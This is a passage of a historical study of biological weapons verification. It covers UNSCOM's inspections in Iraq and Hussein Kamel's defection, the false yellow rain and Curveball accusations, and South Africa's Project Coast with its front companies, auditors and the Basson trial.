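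The Trench, a disarmament website, gives different totals: 42 tonnes imported before 1991, 22 found and 20 missing. The extra 3 tonnes may be the later purchases, since UNSCOM's figure of 39 tonnes covers only 1988.

The balance could not show what Iraq had grown, how much, or where it was. UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had used part of its purchases to make agents for weapons. Other procurement evidence supported this conclusion. Iraq had given one foreign supplier a false certificate that named another site, instead of Al Hakam, as the destination for its equipment. Iraq had also bought machines for filling containers. It said they had been lost in the bombing of Salman Pak, but it had earlier told inspectors that it had moved all the equipment out before the bombing began.

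### The order of events in 1995

UNSCOM's executive chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, visited Baghdad repeatedly that year. The dates below come mainly from UNSCOM's October 1995 *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March | Iraq submits a "full, final and complete" declaration that admits only to the small defensive project |
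| 10 April | UNSCOM reports the missing growth media to the Security Council |
| 29 May to 1 June | Iraqi officials refuse to meet the biological experts travelling with Ekeus |
| 1 July | Iraq admits an offensive program and production at Al Hakam, but denies having made weapons |
| 17 July | Saddam Hussein threatens to stop cooperating unless the Council moves towards lifting sanctions |
| 4 August | Iraq submits a new declaration, which still denies weapons |
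| 7 August | Hussein Kamel leaves Baghdad for Jordan |
| 17 August | Iraq withdraws its declaration and admits having filled weapons and used more sites |
| 20 August | Iraq directs Ekeus to boxes of documents at Kamel's farm |
| By 23 August | Ekeus meets Kamel in Amman |

The March declaration differed so much from what UNSCOM knew that the inspectors saw no point in trying to verify it. UNSCOM's *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) records that Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, offered to resolve the biological issue in late June if the inspectors first declared the other weapons files closed. Ekeus reported in June that most of the chemical and missile work was done, but he did not drop the biological questions. By then governments had sent him more documents that strengthened UNSCOM's case.

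After Kamel left, the Iraqi government blamed him, claiming that he had ordered technical staff to hide information and had not told Aziz. On 20 August, as Ekeus was about to leave for the airfield, an Iraqi general suggested stopping at what he said had been Kamel's farm. The team found a locked chicken house full of boxes, which held more than half a million pages of documents as well as films and computer disks. Most of the papers concerned nuclear work, but many dealt with the biological, chemical and missile programs. Iraq had previously said that it had destroyed all such records in 1991.

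### How much the defector revealed

Iraq had admitted making biological agents more than five weeks before Kamel defected, so his defection did not expose the country's biological weapons program, although people often say it did. Iraq also admitted having biological weapons three days before Ekeus finished his August visit to Baghdad and went on to meet Kamel. Footage in Reuters' *JORDAN* (1995) shows Ekeus commenting on that meeting on 23 August.

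Smithson goes too far the other way by crediting UNSCOM with compelling Iraq to admit both that it had produced agents and that it had put them into weapons. The first claim is well founded, and UNMOVIC also attributes the July admission of production to pressure from inspectors investigating the growth media. But on 4 August, despite the evidence against it, Iraq was still denying that it had weapons and threatening to end cooperation within weeks. It dropped both the denial and the threat thirteen days later, and Kamel's departure is the obvious reason.

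Kamel seems to have had this effect before he told the UN anything. He had run the weapons programs for years, and the government could not know what he would say in Jordan, so it had good reason to confess first. Vladimir Pasechnik had been important because he could explain the Soviet program. Kamel also gave Ekeus what UNSCOM called useful information, but UNSCOM gained more because his former colleagues feared what he might say.

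Without Kamel, the inspectors would probably have missed a good deal. By 1995 they suspected that Iraq had made biological weapons, but they did not know about the work at Al Dawrah or Al Fudaliyah. They had even seen remains of biological weapons in 1991 and 1992 and accepted Iraq's word that they were chemical ones. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999) divides its disarmament work into the years before and after Kamel left. It acknowledges that the documents and later disclosures showed that Iraq had "very substantially misled" UNSCOM for four years.

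Sanctions also make it harder to judge how much credit the inspectors deserve for Iraq's admission in July 1995. Aziz told Ekeus on 30 June that Iraq would address the biological program because it had found positive elements in Ekeus's latest report. Iraq wanted to sell oil, and the unexplained growth media was an obstacle to getting the embargo lifted. The same accounting of growth media might have achieved much less against a state that had nothing to gain from satisfying the inspectors. But the embargo had been in force since 1990 without producing a confession, and Iraq admitted to the program only after UNSCOM had made its denial very hard to believe.

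### Photographs and visits

By the end of May 1995, an American-built U-2 reconnaissance plane had flown 250 missions for UNSCOM, and an inspection team based in Baghdad had flown another 580 over Iraqi sites. Governments lent specialists to interpret the pictures, and two countries also shared some satellite images. UNSCOM found the images helpful for spotting weapons parts being moved and places where Iraq had secretly destroyed equipment, mostly for missiles. Inspectors on the ground could easily miss a convoy that left before they arrived.

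Visits in turn let inspectors correct mistaken readings of the photographs. They could walk through a suspected underground site and find that it was not one. At Al Hakam they could ask what a building was for, look at the equipment and compare the answers with the plans. Members of UNSCOM's resident monitoring teams also joined flights to show the photographers which parts of a site mattered.

The photographs seem to have revealed less about Iraq's biological weapons than the visits did. Al Hakam's air defences and widely spaced bunkers were visible from above, yet no government had listed it as a suspected site. Iraq later said it had based the layout on Muthanna, its main chemical weapons complex, whose purpose foreigners had discovered before the war. An analyst who compared the two might have suspected Al Hakam, but would first have needed a reason to look at that piece of desert. The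 same problem had hampered the search for Soviet factories.

At UNSCOM, the same people planned inspections and assessed the results, and they had little time to study outside information in depth. UNMOVIC later set up separate divisions for operations and analysis and planned to rotate staff between them, so that analysts would learn how reliable field reports were and inspectors would learn how analysts used them. UNMOVIC itself acknowledged that the arrangement had major shortcomings in practice.

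### What export controls achieved

In 1984 a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran-Iraq war. Several governments responded by requiring licences to export certain chemicals, and in 1985 some of them formed the Australia Group, an informal arrangement for coordinating such controls. Its members extended the controls to dual-use biological equipment later in the decade.

Export controls hurt the Iraqi program. When Iraq tried to buy large production equipment for Al Hakam in 1988, the suppliers could not get export licences. UNMOVIC says Iraq acknowledged that the controls had a significant effect on its biological, chemical and missile work. But they did not stop production. Iraq took equipment from its own veterinary laboratories and from the animal-feed plant at Al Taji, which had acquired it for peaceful purposes, and Al Hakam began work in 1989. Iraq could also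 turn to companies in countries with weaker rules. The controls also failed to stop Iraq from importing the 39 tonnes of growth media.

Trade records proved more valuable than refusals. A single purchase could leave records with a manufacturer, several banks, a shipping company and customs officers in more than one country, and Iraq could not destroy them all. UNSCOM even learned from would-be suppliers about failed purchases that Iraq flatly denied having attempted.

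Inspectors could use these records only if governments and companies handed them over. Some suppliers were unwilling to reveal how much they had helped Iraq, and some governments shared their most sensitive information only once they trusted the inspectors to keep it secret. UNSCOM was still waiting for answers from several of them in 1999. The supplier of the growth media cooperated, but inspectors first had to find its packaging in Iraq. Nobody appears to have raised the alarm in 1988, when a trading agency ordered enough media for nearly two hundred years of hospital tests. An exporter that knew how much media hospitals use might have questioned the order.

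In March 1996 the Security Council approved a system that made such comparisons routine. Countries that sold dual-use goods to Iraq had to report the sales to the UN, and Iraq had to report the same purchases. Inspectors could compare the two reports and then check that the goods were where Iraq said they were. They noticed some imports that Iraq had not reported, which Iraq said it had bought from private traders on the "local market". By the time they withdrew in 1998, they had found no sign that Iraq had used declared imports for banned weapons.

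This arrangement went well beyond the Australia Group's controls, because it tracked goods after delivery. It depended on inspectors inside the country. When they left, Iraq stopped sending notifications. Suppliers continued to send theirs, but nobody could check what happened to the goods until inspections resumed in late 2002.

### What Iraq could no longer prove

Iraq destroyed Al Hakam in 1996 under UN supervision. That year inspectors took samples at its dump sites and found raised levels of anthrax spores. Tests in 1991 had missed this physical evidence. UNMOVIC has since argued for taking more samples, using more than one laboratory and keeping material in case better tests become available.

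The balance of growth media had shown that Iraq's story was false, but UNSCOM still could not establish how much agent Iraq had made or whether any was left. Inspectors suspected that Iraq had adjusted the figures in its July draft and August declaration to make production match the missing media. Iraq also said that it had destroyed its weapons and remaining stocks in 1991, without the supervision that the Council required and with few or no records. In 1999 UNSCOM wrote that it could not present a biological material balance, because it had no firm basis for either side of it.

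Even a perfect account of Iraq's past program would not have ruled out a hidden sample of microbes from which Iraq could grow more. Iraq had lied so often that inspectors gave little weight to its denials, even when they may have been true. UNMOVIC eventually concluded that Iraq had destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991, and it found no evidence that the program had resumed. But in 2002 and 2003, American and British leaders mistakenly claimed that Iraq had biological weapons again.

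## False alarms: yellow rain and Iraq in 2003

The United States had made an accusation of this kind that proved false before its claim about Iraq. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, charged that Soviet-backed forces in Laos and Cambodia were attacking villagers and guerrillas with toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Soviet Union was violating the BWC at the time, but nobody has found evidence that it made weapons from the toxins Haig described.

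### The charge of 1981

Most of the alleged attacks were in Laos, against the Hmong, a highland people. The CIA had recruited many of them for a secret army in the 1960s. After the United States left Vietnam in 1975, Laotian and Vietnamese forces attacked Hmong settlements, and tens of thousands fled to Thailand. Some told American officials there that aircraft had dropped poison on them, usually a yellow substance that fell like rain.

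Haig and his successor, George Shultz, listed some 400 attacks between 1975 and mid-1982. They relied on testimony from refugees and Cambodian soldiers, leaves and bark with yellow spots, and a few laboratory results. The laboratory had reported mould toxins called trichothecenes in some of the spots and in blood and urine from alleged victims.

Haig also cited a Laotian defector, a pilot who said he had fired rockets that gave off coloured smoke, which he took to be poison. But Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, found that a US Air Force pilot had questioned the man again and thought it very unlikely that the rockets held poison. The embassy in Bangkok had reported this to Washington more than a year before Haig sent the pilot's story to Congress. Matthew Meselson was a leading critic of the charge and so has a stake in the argument, but much of this evidence comes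 from US government telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act.

### Pollen and bees

In January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British chemical defence laboratory, looked at a yellow spot under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries later examined at least 100 samples and found the same in every one. American officials then revised their theory, suggesting that the Soviet Union had mixed commercially collected pollen with the toxins so that the poison would stay in people's lungs. An army analyst called this a "very clever, clever mixture".

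Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, found two facts that did not fit the weapon explanation. The pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. Spray from one tank should have been much more uniform. In April 1983 Meselson's group described the spots to Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand, and Seeley concluded that they were bee droppings. The pollen grains were also hollow, as they are after a bee has digested their contents.

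It was still unclear whether bees could produce anything like rain. In March 1984, Seeley, Meselson and a Thai bee expert, Pongthep Akratanakul, went to Thailand and saw a large number of bees leave their nests and cover an acre or more with hundreds of thousands of yellow spots. One drop hit Meselson on the forehead, according to a newspaper report, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*. An American government team watched similar showers the next month and noted that the bees flew 40 to 50 feet up and were hard to see, which helps explain why villagers noticed the drops but not the bees.

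Some people in the Chinese province of Jiangsu had made the same mistake in 1976, when they said that aircraft were spraying a yellow poison. Scientists from Nanjing University found pollen in the yellow material, identified it as bee droppings and published their results in 1977. Western investigators did not learn of the article until 1983.

### The witnesses and the laboratory

Bee droppings explained the samples but not the reports of illness and death. The main problem with those reports was how officials had collected them. When US Army doctors visited the camps in 1979, their interpreters chose only refugees who said they had witnessed a chemical attack, so people who doubted that one had happened were unlikely to be interviewed. The first question, "How was your health prior to this incident?", also presupposed that there had been an incident.

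The State and Defense departments sent a joint team to Thailand in November 1983. It used better methods, interviewing witnesses a second time and looking for other people who had been in the same place. One man who had said he saw attacks on a village now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos had supposedly taken place and had never seen one. Over about seven months, the team investigated 36 suspected attacks and found no medical evidence to confirm any of them. Many of the patients' symptoms fitted smoke inhalation, blast injuries or ordinary disease.

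Nearly all the results the government relied on came from one laboratory at the University of Minnesota. It had worked with large amounts of trichothecenes for years, so traces could have contaminated the samples. The US Army's chemical laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British, Swedish and French defence laboratories found none either. The army and British tests included portions of the sample in which the Minnesota laboratory had reported the highest level.

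An internal army report in 1987 counted 24 positive results among 146 controls (about 16 percent), who had not reported an attack. The Minnesota laboratory had found the toxins in nearly 40 percent of samples from alleged victims. The difference could still support the charge, but contamination could account for both figures, and the laboratory never properly reported how it had tested the controls, or in what order. Experiments on monkeys also suggested that traces in the blood would be hard to detect after about six hours, and refugees had usually given blood weeks after the alleged attacks.

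### Why the charge survived

In November 1985 the joint team told Washington that the information about yellow rain in Laos was "too incomplete or implausible" to support conclusions. The government did not publish this assessment. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) records that the government repeated the charge in its reports on Soviet treaty violations from 1984 to 1987. It had not withdrawn the charge by 2008.

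The army's medical intelligence centre argued that the attacks had mostly stopped by the time the joint team arrived, so the team's failure to confirm any was weak evidence about earlier years. That is a reasonable point about the team's own cases, but attacks in those years should have left other evidence. More than half of the 60 interviews summarised in Haig's report mentioned rockets. Refugees had carried out many samples of the yellow material, but nobody ever recovered a chemical rocket. A retired CIA officer recalled that colleagues had questioned hundreds of Vietnamese defectors and prisoners, some of whom had fought in the battles concerned, and that none knew of any such weapon.

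Some critics still object to accounts that treat the bee explanation as settled. It also does not fully explain what happened to the Hmong. Aircraft and artillery did attack them, many were ill or injured, and they had good reason to fear anything that fell from the sky.

### The estimate of October 2002

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies jointly judged with "high confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons, and that its program was larger and more advanced than before the 1991 war. In earlier estimates they had said only that Iraq could have such weapons.

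President George W. Bush later appointed a commission to investigate what had gone wrong. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005) traces the change in the agencies' assessments to 2000, when they began to receive reports that Iraq was making germs in mobile plants. The Carnegie Endowment (2004), an American think tank, argues instead that the unclassified assessments were fairly reasonable until a sudden shift in 2002. The commission's date looks better for biological weapons, because the commission could read the secret assessments. CIA analysts had already written in October 2001 that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three biological agents.

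### One man and a hundred reports

The reports came from an Iraqi, known to American officials as Curveball, who arrived in Germany in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He claimed to have been a project manager for the mobile plants, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *CURVEBALL Background* (2005). The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, records his claim that Iraq had built seven plants and three had begun production.

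German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which sent nearly 100 reports to other American agencies. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. The DIA regarded itself as a "conduit" and did not try to check whether he was reliable, leaving that to analysts elsewhere.

Accounts differ even on what Curveball claimed. Five German officials told the Los Angeles Times, for its article *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that he never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them. But the WMD Commission reports that he claimed to have been present at a production run in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. Translation may have added to the confusion. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) explains that he spoke in English and Arabic, the Germans translated his words into German, and the DIA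 translated the German into English.

The agencies attributed the mobile plants to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four human sources.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA withdrew them as fabricated in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| A man linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group | 1 | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002, but analysts used his report again from July |
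| A fourth source | 1 | The commission judged this source problematic too but published few details |

About 97 percent of the reports therefore came from Curveball. Analysts could easily mistake this repetition for confirmation, because intelligence reports often did not show whether a series came from one person or several. Officials who received short daily briefings had even less chance of noticing that the reports came mostly from one source.

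Other evidence that seemed to confirm Curveball's account also added little. Satellite images and public sources showed that some of the buildings he described existed, but he could have known that without knowing anything about weapons. After the invasion, troops found two trailers. Shown photographs of them, Curveball said that some components resembled those in the mobile plants he had described, but this showed only that he was standing by his account. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

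Curveball's reports also influenced the estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons. One analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been coming to think Iraq had little of its chemical program left, until Curveball's story "pushed" them back towards believing it had one. They reasoned that if Iraq was hiding biological weapons, it was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the estimate would have seen two separate findings, although confidence in the chemical finding depended on the biological one.

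British intelligence had a similar problem. According to the Acronym Institute, a new source had reassured the drafters of the government's September 2002 dossier that Iraq was producing chemical and biological agents. British intelligence withdrew the reports in July 2003, after the person who had supposedly supplied the information denied it.

### The speech to the Security Council

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council. He described a defector's eyewitness account of the mobile plants and said it "has been corroborated by other sources". He had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful claims from the speech.

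By then, Curveball's reliability was already in doubt. An American who met him in 2000 had worried about his drinking. In April 2002 another foreign service was inclined to believe much of his account, but told the CIA that some of his behaviour was "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators". A week before the speech, the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify his information. The day before the speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*, a CIA official wrote in an e-mail that the war was going to happen, but that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning" if there were honest reservations.

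CIA officials gave conflicting accounts of the failure to warn Powell. Tyler Drumheller, who ran the agency's European division, said he had raised the problem with its deputy director, John McLaughlin, and, on the night before the speech, with its director, George Tenet. Both men denied it. The commission could not settle every detail, but it found no evidence that anyone passed the doubts on to Powell.

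### How past lies affected the evidence

The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, and it found no evidence of mobile plants. It judged that Iraq had continued some small-scale work after 1996 under its intelligence service, but found no direct evidence of plans for a new weapons program.

American analysts had reason to be suspicious before the war, because Iraq had hidden its program from inspectors for four years and still could not account for what it had once made. The commission blamed them for demanding proof that Iraq had no weapons and for treating contrary facts as further deception, but not for initially assuming that Iraq might have kept some. In 2001, for example, satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said his trailers used. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool them.

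The gaps in Iraq's accounts in 2002 were also weaker evidence than the missing growth media had been in 1995. They mostly concerned weapons and stocks that Iraq said it had destroyed in 1991 without keeping proper records. Iraq would have had trouble accounting for them whether it had secretly destroyed them or kept them, so analysts could not tell from the gaps which it had done.

Iraq's behaviour made this harder. Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leaders had put themselves in a position where neither further disclosures nor continued denial was likely to get sanctions lifted. Saddam Hussein also wanted to look strong at home and abroad. Before the war, one source told American intelligence that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because that would be suicidal in the Middle East. Intelligence officers tended to dismiss reports like this as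 disinformation.

### What the inspectors had found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. On 14 February their chairman, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that they had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice. They had found no weapons of mass destruction, only a small number of empty chemical munitions. Blix also questioned Powell's use of satellite images as a sign that Iraq was clearing a munitions depot before an inspection (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council*). The images were taken weeks apart, he said, and could just as easily have shown routine work.

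By 7 March the inspectors had searched for the mobile plants and had seen food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but no evidence of banned activity. They had also used ground-penetrating radar at several sites and found no underground factories. In his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Blix said that Iraqi cooperation had sped up since January and that the remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months".

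These results had little effect in Washington or London. Blix could not rule out hidden weapons, and he had told the Council that Iraq's long declaration in December contained no new evidence on the open questions. Earlier inspectors had walked around Al Hakam without recognising it as a weapons plant. Mobile plants would be easier to miss than a fixed factory, so failing to find them was weaker evidence that they did not exist. It was still some evidence, but American analysts had begun to read such failures as signs of concealment. In a memorandum for a senior official, the CIA wrote of the mobile plants that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden".

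According to Global Policy Forum, Britain's official inquiry, led by Lord Butler, was surprised that neither ministers nor intelligence agencies had reassessed their information in early 2003 as inspectors kept finding nothing. The inspectors suspended their work on 18 March, and the invasion began the next day.

### The cost of being wrong

Curveball was not solely responsible for the war, which killed many thousands of people. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and their possible use by terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve and extend American power. If the second group is right, better intelligence might not have prevented the war, but it would have deprived the administration of one of its most effective public arguments.

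A false accusation can also make a true one harder to believe. While American officials were defending the yellow rain charge, they were also accusing the Soviet Union over the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, and they were right about the source of the anthrax. Meselson had doubted the Sverdlovsk charge before yellow rain became an issue, so yellow rain did not cause his doubts. But scientists who heard officials explain bee droppings as a mixture devised by the Soviets had less reason to trust them on anthrax.

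### What the inquiries recommended

The WMD Commission's first concern was that analysts should be able to trace information to its source. The DIA had warned about the man linked to the Iraqi National Congress but had not withdrawn his report or attached the warning to it. Analysts therefore had to remember the warning and recognise his report from its contents, and his claim ended up in Powell's speech. The commission supported linking reports electronically to later warnings. It also supported describing sources more fully, so that readers could tell whether a report confirmed an earlier one or only repeated the same source.

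The commission also wanted teams that would argue against the prevailing view and be "licensed to be troublesome". It said they should not always argue for a greater threat, as an earlier exercise on the Soviet Union had done. But it thought such teams were only a partial answer, because analysts needed to test rival explanations from the start. It also doubted that more attention to Iraqi politics would have changed the estimate, since specialists on the region shared the same assumptions about Saddam Hussein.

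The commission's third recommendation was to state uncertainty where readers would see it. The agencies had called Curveball "credible", apparently meaning that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have thought it meant he was trustworthy. Some of the estimate's caveats came long after the confident conclusions they qualified. The commission wanted analysts to explain their confidence levels and assumptions, and to point out when a finding depended heavily on one source.

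Meselson and Robinson recommend that investigators of alleged attacks avoid leading questions, compare witnesses' accounts, confirm laboratory results at another laboratory and invite outside criticism. The joint team in Thailand did much of this and reached a sound conclusion. Its work had little effect because the US government kept the conclusion secret and went on repeating the charge.

A single witness can still be useful. Vladimir Pasechnik was also a lone witness, but British specialists could question him in person, and later visits to the sites supported his account. Only one American is known to have met Curveball before the war. Investigators in Iraq later learned that he had lost his job in 1995, when he said the mobile program began, and travel records showed that he had been abroad during some of the events he described. When the CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, he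 could not explain how the trailers he described had got past the wall.

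## South Africa: a program run through private companies

South Africa ratified the BWC in November 1975. Six years later its defence force began Project Coast, a secret chemical and biological weapons program that officially lasted until January 1995. Foreign intelligence agencies noticed signs of it early, but most of what the public knows comes from South African police, prosecutors and a truth commission.

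*Project Coast* (Gould and Folb, 2002), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, draws on seized documents, court testimony and two years of interviews with the program's scientists. Gould and Folb had both taken part in the truth commission's investigation, so they were not detached, but they let the scientists check the interview notes and reported court findings that went against their own view. They concluded that the program worked mainly on crowd-control agents and on small amounts of poisons and germs for killing opponents of apartheid, and found no evidence of large biological stocks.

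### The front companies

South Africa's defence force set up three front companies, businesses that looked independent but that it secretly controlled. Delta G Scientific did the chemical work, Roodeplaat Research Laboratories (RRL) did the biological work, and Infladel handled money and administration. The defence force used companies because international sanctions made it hard for the armed forces to buy equipment openly. A company could also pay scientists more than the army did and let them keep in touch with colleagues abroad.

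RRL claimed to do contract research for farming, veterinary and drug companies. Like Biopreparat's cover story, this was partly true. One director estimated that commercial work grew from 5 to about 30 percent of its projects, though it never took more than a tenth of the budget. Some staff published in professional journals. A supplier that checked on RRL would have found a working laboratory with real clients. Anyone who hopes to recognise a weapons program from customer checks, including sellers of AI tools and synthetic DNA, faces the same problem.

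The companies were small. RRL had 31 technical professionals, and Delta G employed 165 people in 1987, of whom perhaps 20 were research scientists. Daan Goosen, a vet who directed an animal research centre at a Pretoria hospital, became RRL's first head and recruited colleagues he already knew and trusted. New scientists signed secrecy agreements and went through security checks, so they should have known that the military was involved.

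Some scientists still did not realise whom they worked for. Lucia Steenkamp, a chemist at Delta G, was writing a doctorate connected with AIDS research. Every four months she reported to Wouter Basson, the army officer in charge of Project Coast, believing he was a client from Armscor, the state arms company. But Gould and Folb found that the purpose of both companies was an open secret among Afrikaans-speaking researchers, who jokingly called Delta G "the secretive organisation". A foreign government with contacts in Pretoria's university departments could probably have learned a good deal about the program.

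### Basson and his superiors

Basson, a doctor who later practised as a cardiologist, was about 30 when he became project officer in 1981. Officially, he reported to the surgeon-general, and a committee of senior officers approved his plans and budgets. But the committee met mainly to discuss money, and its members lacked the training to judge the science. A judge later summed up its attitude as "We give the money. You bring the product." Basson also took orders from special forces and other security services without the surgeon-general's knowledge.

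Daniel Knobel, surgeon-general from 1988, said he visited Delta G once, on a Sunday, and RRL twice, after working hours. He testified that he relied on Basson for everything he knew about the program. Gould and Folb do not think Basson could have escaped control without help. They think it more likely that his superiors accepted weak supervision so that they could later deny knowledge.

Jan Lourens, an engineer who ran several of the program's suppliers, gave evidence that supports this. He said he told Knobel about assassination devices he had helped make, then tried to see the defence minister, Roelf Meyer. Meyer referred him back to Knobel, who sent him to General Kat Liebenberg. According to Lourens, Liebenberg said "those toys are mine" and asked for them back. Lourens instead buried them on his farm, where they stayed until prosecutors had them dug up in 1997. If his account is accurate,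 at least one senior general knew much more than the committee's papers showed, and an insider had nobody independent to complain to.

### Where the money went

The state allocated about 418 million rand to Project Coast between April 1983 and February 1992. Much of the money for purchases passed through military intelligence to foreign bank accounts, and Basson's signature was enough to start a transfer. The internal auditor checked that the forms carried the right signatures and that spending stayed within budget. The external auditor relied on documents and assurances from Basson. Neither auditor went to see whether the equipment existed. When the defence force's inspector-general asked for an independent audit, Basson advised against it on security grounds, and the committee agreed.

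In 1990 and 1991 the military transferred both companies to their managers on generous terms. It valued Delta G at 20 million rand, but the state paid 37 million to cancel its research contracts with the company. Delta G's managing director, Philip Mijburgh, was the nephew of Magnus Malan, the defence minister who approved the deal. The finance minister later testified that nobody had told him the two men were related. Wynand Swanepoel, who had replaced Goosen at RRL, admitted he had invested 50,000 rand and received about 4 million.

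Journalists reported on these sales, and in 1992 the Office for Serious Economic Offences, a state agency that investigated fraud, opened an inquiry. The defence force's finance chief also asked for the project's contracts that year but never received them. The fraud investigators sent questions to Knobel, who had to get many of the answers from Basson, the man whose spending they were examining.

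### What foreign governments did

The United States had several early chances to learn about the program. In 1981 Basson approached an American military doctor, W. S. Augerson, at a conference in Texas and offered information about Soviet weapons, and Augerson reported the conversation. A former deputy head of South African military intelligence recalled that around 1985 or 1986 a CIA officer asked him whether Basson was now "the main brain" in this field. In 1990 American authorities arrested a buyer for Delta G in an unrelated export case, and Basson accompanied him to court. Gould and Folb could not establish whether the US government quietly tolerated the program or its agencies failed to pass on what they knew.

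President F. W. de Klerk, who took office in 1989, acted before any foreign government protested. James (2026), in *De Klerk shocked when Project Coast revealed as apartheid biological weapons programme*, credits him with suspending those involved. But in March 1991 De Klerk had ordered the project to make no lethal chemical agents, so he knew something about it two years before the army dismissed Basson. The dismissal followed General Pierre Steyn's inquiry into covert military units. During the inquiry, Steyn's house was burgled and his computer was stolen. The army then re-employed Basson for a year to wind up the project.

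In December 1993 South Africa told other BWC members that it had never had an offensive biological program, only two defensive ones. The American and British ambassadors objected when they met De Klerk on 11 April 1994, about two weeks before the country's first democratic election. They said their governments knew what the program had involved. They asked for a full briefing, proof that the work had ended, a public statement and an investigation of abuses. They also wanted him to inform Nelson Mandela, who was about to become president. They were especially worried about Basson's trips to Libya, where he said he was advising on a railway.

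South African officials briefed foreign experts for three days and let them visit the biological site, but refused to admit to offensive work. Five days before Mandela's inauguration, De Klerk had still not told him about the program, so the Americans alerted Mandela's colleague Thabo Mbeki. Mandela received a short briefing soon afterwards. In August, Knobel gave him a fuller briefing that described the biological research as purely defensive.

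Britain and the United States protested again in January 1995. The new government agreed to rehire Basson as a military cardiologist, mainly to keep him in the country and under supervision. Its next BWC declaration still denied any offensive program but now listed a single defensive program, from 1987 to 1992. The declaration also mentioned work on viruses, for which RRL had neither the equipment nor the expertise. Any treaty member could have compared the two declarations and asked why they differed, including formally through the BWC's consultation procedure. Britain and the United States preferred to deal with the matter in private.

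### The arrest and the trunks

Drug detectives arrested Basson in January 1997 on suspicion of dealing Ecstasy. Shortly afterwards, investigators found trunks full of Project Coast papers at an associate's home. The National Intelligence Agency seized the papers and gave access to prosecutors and the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which was investigating apartheid-era abuses.

Goosen later testified that the trunks held 203 project files, 177 on biological weapons and 26 on commercial work. Only 34 of the 177 dealt with antidotes or treatment. That breakdown is hard to reconcile with a defensive program. Goosen was not a neutral witness, since RRL had dismissed him in 1986 and he testified for the prosecution, but others could check his count against the files. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* describes a list written by RRL's head of research as "a clear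 indication" that people in the program meant to poison individuals.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission held public hearings in June and July 1998. It could subpoena witnesses, and people who confessed could apply for amnesty, which gave them a reason to talk. Lawyers for Basson and Mijburgh filed an application during the hearings, but both men eventually testified. The commission left most of the financial questions to the fraud investigators because fraud was outside its mandate.

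| Body | What it could do | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud investigators, from 1992 | Question officials and trace payments | Knobel relied on Basson for answers |
| American and British governments, 1994 to 1995 | Apply diplomatic pressure | South Africa decided what to tell them |
| Drug police, 1997 | Arrest and search | They were investigating a drug case |
| Truth commission, 1998 | Subpoena witnesses and hear them in public | It had no mandate to investigate fraud |
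| High Court, 1999 to 2002 | Hear sworn evidence and test it by cross-examination | It had to decide one man's guilt |

Reporters and campaigners also had to press for information. Burgess and Purkitt, in a study for a US Air Force research institute, credit them with helping to secure public disclosure at Basson's bail hearing. But a judge closed the part of the bail proceedings on fraud, where witnesses named many of Basson's foreign contacts.

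### The acquittal

Basson's trial opened in October 1999. According to WSWS's *South Africa* (2002), he faced 46 charges and the prosecution called 153 witnesses. Judge Willie Hartzenberg acquitted him of everything on 11 April 2002. Hartzenberg had already ruled that the court had no power to try murders committed abroad. He believed soldiers' accounts of their own part in killings, but thought they had implicated Basson to avoid prosecution.

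The fraud charges depended on who owned a group of Cayman Islands companies. A forensic auditor, Hennie Bruwer, concluded that Basson owned them. The prosecution alleged that he had misappropriated 37 million rand. Basson said the companies had foreign owners, and that he had posed as an international businessman so that nobody could trace purchases to the army. Hartzenberg accepted this and found that the project had deliberately laid the paper trail that misled Bruwer.

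Financial records are therefore less reliable evidence here than they first appear. People running a secret program falsify documents to hide it, so a false invoice may be evidence of theft or of official policy. UNSCOM avoided this problem in Iraq by comparing a foreign seller's figures with stocks that inspectors could weigh. In South Africa nobody had counted the goods when they arrived, and by the time of the trial it was too late.

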